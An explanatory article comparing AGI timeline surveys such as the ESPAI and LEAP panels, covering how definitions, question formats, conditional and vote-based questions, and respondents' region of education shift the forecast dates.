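# How AGI timeline estimates differ between communities, sectors and regions

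## What do surveys of AGI timelines ask, and whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for when it has arrived, and published estimates of when it, or something like it, will arrive range from the late 2020s into the next century. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009. Surveys now also include economists, policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy and members of the public. These groups give different dates, partly because they disagree about AI and perhaps also because the surveys put different questions to different people in different years.

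### What a timeline estimate is

A timeline estimate is a forecast of when a defined level of AI will arrive. It is usually reported as a date taken from a cumulative distribution function, a curve that shows the probability of arrival by each year. For example, someone might think AGI is unlikely within five years and more likely than not within thirty, with a 10% chance that it never arrives. Their curve would rise over time and level off at 90%.

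The "50% year" is the year in which the line crosses the halfway mark, by which the person thinks AGI is as likely to have arrived as not. It need not be the year they consider most likely, which can be much earlier if the curve has a long tail. Readers could easily confuse the two in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. As Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the scenario represented a modal forecast (the most likely course of events), not a median, and its authors' mode is earlier than their median.

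A 50% year also doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the combined forecast put the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Someone who sees only the 2047 figure will probably assume the group expects little to happen for two decades. Two groups could give the same 50% year and still disagree sharply about the chance of it happening in the next five years.

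AI Impacts, the research organisation that runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), asks each respondent for three points on a curve showing the probability that an event will have happened by a given year. No survey asks for the whole curve. ESPAI uses one of two formats for each respondent. With fixed probabilities, the respondent gives the number of years until the chance of the event reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. With fixed years, the respondent gives the chance that the event will have happened within, usually, 10, 20 and 50 years. Both formats describe the same curve, so the choice should not matter, but fixed years produce later dates.

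AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. The group's 50% year is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which can differ from the middle respondent's 50% year.

### Three events: HLMI, FAOL and AGI

AI Impacts asks about two events and calls neither of them AGI. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone has adopted them. They also have to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so a researcher who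 expects a war to halt AI research must leave that out of the answer.

The other event is full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The same exception for jurors and the same instruction about feasibility apply. Unlike the first question, this one does not ask respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. Before answering it, they also forecast the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then name an existing job that they think will be among the last to be automated.

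The 2023 survey put the 50% year for HLMI at 2047 and for FAOL at 2116, even though the two events sound nearly the same. Occupations more or less consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and write that they do not know what accounts for it. In a preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may slip into forecasting adoption despite the instruction not to.

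The third definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In the spring of 2026 its panelists answered a question about AGI under that name. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
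- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This target is mostly easier to meet than HLMI. It leaves out jobs such as plumbing and surgery, along with the hardest tenth of the tasks in each remaining job. Leaving out the hardest tasks matters a lot for the date, because a definition that requires *every* task isn't met until machines can do the hardest one. The machine may also cost five times as much as a human, whereas HLMI must be cheaper. LEAP's target is harder in two respects, since the system must be on the market, which HLMI does not require, and it must beat a very good professional. A footnote to the same article gives yet another wording, which requires "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

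LEAP asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and then for the year in which they expect this *if it happens at all*. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

The 50% estimate for 2050 is conditional, so these figures imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of an agreed AGI by then. For the unconditional chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). That is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065, so a straight line between them gives 2057 or 2058. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers as if one person had given them all, but it shows that removing the condition alone makes the 50% year about seven years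 later.

### The ESPAI series

AI Impacts ran the ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveying people who publish at leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded the survey to six venues by adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. It wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 answered. The journal version of the 2023 results appeared in October 2025, two years after the fieldwork. The fourth round, in December 2024, surveyed more than 1,000 authors from top conferences, according to Todd. AI Impacts did not release the report until September 2026.

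Because of these delays, a newly published ESPAI figure can be rather old. The December 2024 answers became public 21 months later, and AI had changed a great deal in between.

AI Impacts tried to keep its sample from tilting toward people with strong views. Its *FAQ* on methods says that the 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that the organisation paid respondents and sent many reminders. Before the survey went out, test respondents took it while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. The questions have stayed almost identical from round to round, apart from some additions and small edits, which makes the rounds comparable.

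The survey is also a set of experiments. At each stage, each respondent randomly receives one of several questions or versions of a question, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of the sample. Because assignment is random, the people who get fixed years should hold the same views, on average, as the people who get fixed probabilities. If their answers differ by more than sampling noise, the wording caused the difference. Few other surveys of AI timelines can isolate the effect of wording in this way.

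Because respondents were randomly assigned questions, the number who answered a question can be much smaller than the number who took the survey. The 2047 figure for HLMI is often attributed to "2,778 researchers", but 1,714 people answered that question, about half in each format, and 774 answered the one about FAOL. AI Impacts says that, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, in reply to people who take the smaller numbers as a sign that respondents skipped questions they disliked.

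### The LEAP panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and works differently. Instead of drawing a fresh sample every year or so, the Forecasting Research Institute sends a short survey roughly every month to the same people, with five or six forecasting questions each time. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three waves. They fall into four groups:

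- 76 computer scientists, more than half of them professors
- 76 people from the AI industry, 20 of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
- 68 economists, mostly professors
- 119 policy researchers, from think tanks and institutes such as Brookings and RAND

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have top records in past forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency. Its questions were about geopolitics, mostly over short horizons, so their results are evidence of general forecasting skill rather than special knowledge of AI. The public group consists largely of people who had shown unusual commitment in the institute's earlier studies. Murphy and colleagues weight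 their answers to match the US population on characteristics such as age, income and party.

Murphy and colleagues construct LEAP's "median expert" by weighting the four expert groups equally, so economists and policy researchers together count for half. Everyone surveyed in the ESPAI has published at an AI venue. A headline about what "AI experts" believe can therefore refer to two quite different groups. LEAP also classifies people by their current employer, so a scientist invited for her widely cited papers counts as industry if she now works at an AI company, while the ESPAI counts her simply as an author.

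LEAP panelists write out their reasons, can win prizes for accuracy, and spend longer on their answers than most survey respondents do. The median expert took 44 minutes per wave, and the median superforecaster took 90.

Each monthly survey wave has its own theme, so the questions do not repeat every month. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, Wave 9 dealt with catastrophes, authoritarianism and cybercrime, and Wave 10 with health, longevity and wealth. The AGI question above comes from Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

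### Why the headline years do not subtract

| Dataset | Population | Date | Size | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2016 | 352 | HLMI; FAOL |
| ESPAI 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | June–August 2022 | 738 | HLMI; FAOL |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | 2,778 (HLMI 1,714; FAOL 774) | HLMI; FAOL |
| ESPAI 2024 | Authors at top AI conferences | December 2024 | Over 1,000 | Nearly the same questions as in 2023 |
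| LEAP Waves 1–3 | Four expert groups, superforecasters, US public | From June 2025 | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 public | Speed of AI progress by 2030; AI's impact by 2040 |
| LEAP Wave 8 | The same panel | April–May 2026 | 264 experts and superforecasters had also completed Wave 1 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, before 2100 |

The ESPAI of 2023 gives 2047 and LEAP's Wave 8 gives 2050, but the surveys differ too much for the gap to show that LEAP's experts expect AGI three years later than AI authors do. They ask about different events, and most of those differences should make LEAP's date earlier. LEAP's figure is also conditional, which makes it look earlier than it is, whereas the curves that AI Impacts fits to the ESPAI answers all eventually reach 100%. The ESPAI surveyed AI authors, while economists and policy people carry half the weight in LEAP's sample. The fieldwork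 was two and a half years apart, and AI progressed in between. The ESPAI figure comes from an average of curves and LEAP's from a median of individual answers. The effects of these differences partly cancel out, and the size of most of them is unknown.

Estimates can't be reliably adjusted for differences in definition. Researchers can observe the effect of a definition directly in only one place, the ESPAI's comparison of HLMI with FAOL, and the survey's designers cannot explain the 69-year gap it shows. An adjustment based on that gap would be so uncertain that it could turn a three-year difference into almost any number.

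The mismatch is even greater outside these two series. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, superforecasters and subject experts forecast and debated long-run questions, including when a single system would meet a specified list of criteria. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. That could happen before machines can rewire a house, which HLMI requires. This small group of forecasters probably does disagree with the typical conference author, but the twenty-year gap between 2027 and 2047 doesn't measure that disagreement, because the dates are for different events.

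### Three kinds of comparison

The best evidence that one group expects AGI sooner than another comes from comparing groups within one survey. In LEAP's Wave 8, the median superforecaster gave 2047 and the median expert gave 2050, both on the condition that AGI comes before 2100 and both with a probability of 80%. The two groups read the same definition in the same three weeks, and the institute summarised their answers in the same way. Wording, date and method therefore cannot explain the gap unless the groups understood the words differently. The remaining explanations are a difference of opinion, chance, or a difference in who from each group agreed to take part. With 60 superforecasters on the panel, chance could plausibly explain a gap of three years.

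Comparing groups *across surveys* is the weakest of the methods, for the reasons shown in the table. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection effects and framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys, and a comparison across surveys is exposed to both in each survey it uses. The comparison is more reliable when the question and the population stay the same, as they nearly do from one ESPAI round to the next. On the same question, the 50% year for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. AI Impacts had added four venues between the rounds, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old ones. This is decent evidence that opinion in the field moved, but it cannot show whether individual researchers changed their minds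 or a different mix of researchers answered.

Finding out whether people have changed their minds requires asking the same people the same question over time, so that a change in the sample cannot explain a change in the answers. LEAP is designed to do this, and by Wave 8 it could match 264 experts and superforecasters to their own answers from the summer of 2025. However, some people leave the panel, and those who stay may not be typical. 23% fewer experts completed Wave 2 than Wave 1, though the losses then slowed. Panelists can also see how others answered once the institute publishes its results, so part of any change may be people moving toward their colleagues' answers.

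Comparing groups within one survey is the best way to measure the gap between them, and following the same people over time is the best way to tell whether opinion has moved. A panel that includes several groups can do both, and LEAP provides one early example. In Waves 1 and 8, panelists forecast where AI's impact by 2040 will rank on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level, though neither the question nor the respondents had changed. However, the question was about the size of AI's impact, not the date of AGI.

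## How far do answers move when only the question changes?

A gap between two groups is evidence of disagreement only if it is larger than wording alone can produce. ESPAI measures the effect of wording best, because AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different wordings. With hundreds of respondents per wording, chance differences are small, so a gap of several decades has to come from the question.

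"The question" here means everything that one group read and the other did not, including the instructions and any earlier questions in the same block. Random assignment shows that these differences together moved the answers, but not which of them did. This is the main difficulty in interpreting ESPAI's largest wording effect.

### Tasks or occupations

In each round, AI Impacts put the HLMI question (every task) and the FAOL question (every occupation) to separate random subsets. The preprint by Grace and colleagues sets the combined forecasts side by side:

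| Round | HLMI, 10% year | FAOL, 10% year | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The journal version gives 2136 instead of 2138 for the 2016 round.) Only 97 people in 2016 and 202 in 2022 gave FAOL forecasts, so the gap's rise to 104 years and fall back to 69 may be partly noise. The gap itself is not noise, since it was more than sixty years in all three rounds, including 2023, when 774 people answered.

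In 2023 the combined forecast put a 10% chance of machines doing every task 4 years after the survey, and a 50% chance 24 years after it. For every occupation, the waits were 14 and 93 years, or about three and a half to four times as long. The ratio was also about four in 2022, and between two and three in 2016. The occupation wording therefore lengthens the wait roughly in proportion across the whole curve, instead of just adding a fixed number of years.

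The gap also appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, so the fitted curves are not the cause. In 2023, respondents who gave the chance of HLMI within twenty years had a median answer of 30% and a mean of 34.7%. Others used the same answer format to give the chance of FAOL within twenty years, and their median was 2% and their mean 12.3%.

AI Impacts also estimates a date in a third way. It asks researchers how far their own area of AI has come toward human-level performance since they started working in it, and extends that rate into the future. Grace and colleagues report that the median projection in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only modestly, because each researcher's projection covers one area of AI, not all human work, and ignores any acceleration.

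Readers mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cite the 2023 preprint and found seven that reported at least one of the two results. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both and none gave only FAOL. "AI researchers expect machines to outperform people by 2047" is a fair summary of half the evidence, and a sentence giving the FAOL date of 2116 would be equally fair.

### What might cause the gap

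Grace and colleagues suggest four possible causes, all conjectures. They report no experiment that distinguishes between them, though some of the survey's other answers are relevant to each.

One difference is that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. As a rough check using the raw averages, suppose HLMI and FAOL are the same event and only a disruption can delay it. The 12.3% for FAOL within twenty years must then be at least the 34.7% for HLMI multiplied by the chance of no disruption, so that chance is at most about 35%. Respondents would have to think that a disruption big enough to delay automation is at least about 65% likely within twenty years, which is hard to believe of AI researchers as a group.

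Another possible cause is the questions about single jobs that come before the FAOL question. Respondents may still be thinking of a job that seems hard to automate when they reach the final question. AI Impacts could test this quite easily by dropping the earlier questions for a random half of the FAOL group.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first ESPAI round, includes forecasts for the full automation of one of those jobs, AI researcher. The 50% point was 80 years away for respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 for Asia and 124 for North America. Yet the HLMI group expected machines to do every task, presumably including AI research, within 45 years. The gap therefore appears even when the question is about a single occupation.

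This also counts against the idea that "occupations" makes people think of physical work and "tasks" does not. AI research is a desk job, as are many of the jobs that respondents in 2023 named as likely to be among the last to be automated. The preprint sorts these answers into standard occupational categories, and the largest was "Computer and Mathematical" with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which involves a lot of physical work, came third with 56, then management with 49 and the arts and media with 39. Construction and repair work was not in the top five, though one would expect it to rank higher if robotics were the main worry.

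The remaining suggestion is that when people think about occupations, they start to predict adoption instead of feasibility. This is plausible, since jobs bring employers, unions and licences to mind more than tasks do. Grace and colleagues base this idea, like the one about physical work, on their experience of testing the questions. But the date for AI researchers doesn't fit this explanation well either, because AI companies are among the employers least likely to hesitate to automate that job.

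Respondents may not think of a job as the sum of its tasks. The preprint calls the relationship between the two "debatable", and a researcher who can imagine a machine doing each of her tasks may still be unable to imagine it doing her job. If so, neither date is a mistake, and researchers don't have a single settled opinion behind both answers. Adamczewski treats the questions as two framings of the same thing and pools them, which gives a 50% chance by 2073.

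### Asking for years or for probabilities

The other ESPAI experiment keeps the event the same and changes only the form of the answer. Half of the respondents are given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and the other half are given fixed years and asked for probabilities. Each person keeps the same format for the whole survey. This is a cleaner experiment than the comparison of HLMI with FAOL because neither version adds a clause or a block of questions.

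In 2023, people who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. In 2022, the figures were 29 and 46 years, according to *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022). For 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a regression coefficient of −0.34 on the logarithm of the years until HLMI for people who gave years, after controlling for region, gender, seniority and citations. Their dates were therefore about 29% closer (e^−0.34 is 0.71). The standard error is 0.17, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 49%. The 2016 result would be weak evidence on its own, but the later surveys make it convincing.

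Here too the raw answers show the effect before any curve fitting. In 2023, the median respondent who gave years said that HLMI would have a 50% chance after 20 years. The median respondent who gave a probability for 20 years said 30%, and the median only reached 50% at the 40-year mark. (The longest horizon for HLMI is 40 years, not the 50 in the other questions. This was a slip in an early round, and AI Impacts has kept it so that the rounds stay comparable.)

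The same thing happens with events that are much easier to picture. In the fixed-years format, the median answer was a 50% chance that retail salespeople's work would be fully automated by 2043. Among people asked to name the year for a 50% chance, only about 15% chose 2043 or later.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites earlier forecasting research that found the same kind of difference but gave no clear guidance on which format is more accurate. AI Impacts therefore gives the two equal weight, and the familiar 2047 estimate is a compromise between them. A survey that asked only for years would have reported 2040, and one that asked only for probabilities would have reported 2057.

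Several surveys before 2016 used only fixed probabilities, without this compromise between formats, so their dates should look earlier than ESPAI's even if the respondents held identical views. They also tended to use easier definitions. One required a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, rather than every task better and more cheaply. A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers changed the definition of HLMI again, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable for that reason.

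When the wording does match, different groups can give similar answers. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked other experts an HLMI question almost identical to ESPAI's. The median year given for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 among the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 ESPAI. Those gaps of four and eight years are much smaller than the seventeen-year gap between the two formats in 2022 and 2023.

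The format matters much less for measuring change. Between 2022 and 2023 the expected wait for HLMI fell by 12 years in both groups, from 29 to 17 among people who gave years and from 46 to 34 among people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues also tested the shift among the people who gave years, using a method that limits the influence of extreme answers, and found a fall of 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). So a survey can be a good guide to whether researchers' expectations have moved even if it is a poor guide to when they expect HLMI.

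Together the two experiments give a rough estimate of how far apart two groups' answers could be because of the question alone. If one group gave years and the other gave probabilities, the format could make one group's predicted wait twice as long as the other's. Asking one group about tasks and the other about occupations could make it three or four times as long. Some group differences are large even by this standard. In the 2016 regression, the coefficient for having studied in North America rather than Asia was three times as large as the one for format.

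Comparing groups within one survey removes most of this problem, but only if the groups react to the wording in the same way. Experts and the public may react differently. The preprint cites a study of the risk of human extinction from AI in which college graduates' answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question listed the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training might protect them from such extreme swings. If so, a gap between experts and the public could grow or shrink with the wording even when both groups answer the same question.

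### When the forecast is about a vote

Unlike ESPAI, LEAP sometimes asks panelists to forecast what the panel itself will say. In the panel's first waves, the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario.

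The institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. A footnote described it differently again, as the probability that panelists would choose that scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, noticed the problem. Another member, who writes as titotal, then explained why it matters.

Take someone who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress and who thinks the panel is good but not perfect at recognising it. In titotal's examples, the right answer depends on which question this person is answering:

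- Asked for the chance of rapid progress, they should say 23%.
- Asked for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, they should say 36%. This assumes that the panel picks "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2).
- Asked for the share of panelists who will choose "rapid", they should say about 35%, if they expect 86% of panelists to choose it in a rapid world and 20% otherwise.

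Even the last answer depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes. If it penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier of the two worlds.

If all the panelists had reasoned this way, with 86% and 20% as the two shares, an average forecast of 23% would imply that they gave rapid progress an average probability of less than 5%. Probably few did, because the question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what they were supposed to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress while others forecast the vote, and nobody can now tell which answers are which.

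The institute accepted the point about its text and changed three passages. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute's staff also defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but a vote has a definite result, so the institute can score the forecasts and learn who is accurate. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that a forecast of the vote is useful even from a panelist who would call any outcome "rapid", because it separates his own view from his view of his peers. He also argued that the report's five main findings don't depend on this question, since each rests on several pieces of evidence.

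That last argument is fair, and titotal agrees that the problem doesn't undermine the report as a whole. The other arguments justify asking about the vote, but not asking *only* about the vote. A forecast of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panel will split evenly whatever happens. titotal suggests asking for the person's own probability first, then adding a question about the panel that the institute can score. This would make the survey longer, but it would separate people's beliefs about progress from their beliefs about the panel.

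Bouchard also objects that the slow scenario already includes a good deal of progress, such as household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The correction doesn't address this. Forecasters on the platform Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. A panelist who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to choose it as the closest match, and its label may make that much progress seem like the minimum. No one tested a milder version on a random half of the panel, so the size of this effect is unknown.

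### LEAP's date for AGI

The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on a vote, though in a simpler way. Panelists gave a probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so the median answer of 80% can be read as an ordinary probability. But they were still forecasting the panel's judgment as well as the technology. Someone who expects a qualifying system in 2045, and thinks colleagues will argue for five years about whether it really beats professionals in every non-physical occupation, should answer 2050. If they expect the panel to agree too early, they should give a date before the system arrives. With such a demanding definition, the panel seems more likely to agree late than early, but LEAP has not published a version of the question without the vote for comparison.

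Removing the condition also moves the experts' 50% year, from 2050 to about 2057 with an 80% chance of a vote before 2100. With the same conditional dates, the unconditional 50% year would be about 2053 if that chance were 90%, and about 2063 if it were 70%. A panelist who put the chance below 50% would have no 50% year this century, but could still give 2050 as the conditional date. Two groups could therefore report the same conditional year even if one thinks AGI is likely and the other doubts that it will come at all.

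Readers can easily miss this. The Forecasting Research Institute states the question in full in its article on Wave 8, but the heading above the result gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI without mentioning the vote or the condition.

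## Do researchers from Asia expect human-level AI sooner than those from North America?

Surveys in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023 of people who publish at AI conferences all found that researchers educated in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than those educated in North America. Question wording can't easily explain this, because both groups got roughly the same mix of question formats. The size of the gap is less certain. It was 44 years in 2016 and 11 years in 2023, but the groups compared were not the same in both years, and the gap in years would have shrunk a lot even if the regions still disagreed as strongly as before.

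### The 2016 gap

The 44-year figure comes from the first ESPAI round. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the combined forecast of respondents who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, by 2046. For those who had studied in North America, it was 74 years, by 2090. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, with a median of 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

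Only 259 people answered the HLMI question in 2016. About 30% of the survey's respondents had studied in Asia and 25% in North America, so if the HLMI group had the same mix, the two dates come from only about 80 and 65 people. The combined curves also rise slowly, so a modest difference in probability can shift the date by decades.

The paper's regression on the logarithm of the wait gives a better idea of the uncertainty. The coefficient for North America relative to Asia is 1.05, so people who had studied in North America gave waits about 2.9 times as long (e^1.05) as otherwise similar people who had studied in Asia. With a standard error of 0.21, the 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 4.3 times. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Gender, citations and seniority did not predict the dates.

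Respondents who had studied in Europe fell between the Asian and North American groups, expecting a wait about 1.7 times as long as the Asian group's. The survey counted the Middle East separately, and respondents who had studied there gave dates statistically indistinguishable from the Asian group's. So it is unclear whether the Asian group's forecasts were unusually early or the North American group's were unusually late.

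A separate and smaller set of respondents forecast the automation of jobs. The Asian group's dates were again earlier than the North American group's, but by very different amounts:

| Years until a 50% chance of full automation (2016) | Asia | Europe | North America | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
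| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 1.1 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 1.6 |

The same people gave the forecasts in all five rows, so the rows don't confirm the regional difference independently of each other. Since 97 people gave FAOL forecasts in 2016, there were probably about 30 in the Asian group and 25 in the North American one. The numbers also look noisy. The Asian group's date for automating every occupation is five years before its date for automating AI researchers, which is impossible if AI research is an occupation. Still, different people answered the HLMI question, so a regional difference in the same direction here is some independent support for that result.

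### What "from Asia" means

The surveys compare people by where they took their undergraduate degree, although a heading in the 2016 paper reads "Asians expect HLMI 44 years before North Americans". The location of the degree is a proxy for country of origin, since students often take a first degree in the country where they were born. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that this method misclassifies up to 20% of people. If the errors are random, they mix the groups and make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

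Where people took their first degree is a poor guide to where they work. Many of the Asian respondents in 2016 were studying or working outside Asia. These surveys count someone with a first degree from Beijing as Asian even if she now works in California, and someone born in Seoul as North American if she went to college in Boston.

The gap therefore shows that earlier dates are associated with something about where people grew up or first studied. That could be culture, university teaching, or the kind of person who goes into AI research in each region, and the proxy doesn't separate these explanations. The gap is also weak evidence about the influence of workplaces. A survey could test that influence by comparing Asian-educated researchers who moved to North America with those who stayed in Asia. If the movers gave dates close to those of their North American colleagues, the workplace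 (or the choice to move) would probably matter more than the first degree. Neither the 2016 nor the 2019 regression includes where people live now.

### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML in late 2019. They defined human-level AI as machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is an easier standard than ESPAI's. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2060.

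The regional comparison again comes from regressions, this time on 289 people. With controls for gender and years since the degree, the North American group expected to wait 1.6 times as long as the Asian group (a coefficient of −0.47 for Asia relative to North America). The 95% interval runs from 1.02 times, which is barely any difference, to 2.5 times. The European group again fell in between, but its difference from North America was well within what chance could produce.

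Zhang and colleagues say the Asian group's timelines are 49% shorter, apparently because they read a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage. They also write that only question format was significant in their fullest model, but their table for that model marks the Asia coefficient as significant at the 5% level.

A more important caveat is that none of Zhang and colleagues' significant results would remain significant under Holm's correction, a stricter standard for studies that test many variables at once. Without it, a few variables will usually pass by chance. They ask anyone who cites the results to mention this caveat. It matters less for region than for the other variables, because the 2016 survey had already given a reason to expect a difference in this direction, but the 2019 result would not be convincing on its own.

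The estimated ratio fell from 2.9 in 2016 to 1.6. The drop could reflect a real change or the easier definition, but chance is also a reasonable explanation, since a simple test comparing the two coefficients gives a p-value of about 0.06.

The same project also recontacted people from the 2016 survey, which could have shown whether individuals' forecasts had moved closer together. But the researchers could match forecasts across the two years for only 49 of them. Of those who responded again, 14% had studied in Asia, and at that rate the Asian group would have had about seven people.

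### From 44 years to 11

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The groups were far larger this time, with 624 people from Asia, 499 from Europe, 414 from North America and 72 from other regions. The difference between Asia and North America was statistically significant in 2023, as it had been in 2016 and 2022. The appendix plots a separate curve for each region but does not state how many years separate Asia and North America.

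Comparing the 2016 and 2023 figures overstates how far the regions have converged, mainly because the 2016 figure compares Asia with North America alone, the group with the latest forecasts, while the 2023 figure compares Asia with all other regions. The 2016 regression allows a rough correction. Weighting each region's coefficient by its share of the respondents gives waits about 1.9 times as long outside Asia as in the Asian group. If the Asian group's wait was 30 years, everyone else's was about 57, so the 2016 gap, measured the same way as in 2023, was about 27 years instead of 44.

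The other problem is that everyone's dates moved closer. The combined wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023. If both groups' waits had shrunk in that proportion, a gap of 27 years would have become 14, with no change in how strongly they disagreed. The regression's ratio for North America is a little higher than the ratio between the combined forecasts (2.9 against 2.5), and scaling the coefficients down to match gives an expected gap of 12 years. The observed gap was 11 years, very close to what the shorter waits alone would produce.

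Ratios are a better measure here because they don't shrink automatically when all the dates get closer:

| Survey | Comparison | Gap in years | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, combined forecasts | North America v. Asia | 44 | 2.5 |
| 2016, medians | USA v. China | 48 | 2.7 |
| 2016, regression | North America v. Asia | – | 2.9 (1.9 to 4.3) |
| 2016, rough estimate | All other regions v. Asia | 22 to 27 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
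| 2019, regression | North America v. Asia | – | 1.6 (1.02 to 2.5) |
| 2023 | All other regions v. Asia | 11 | About 1.6 |

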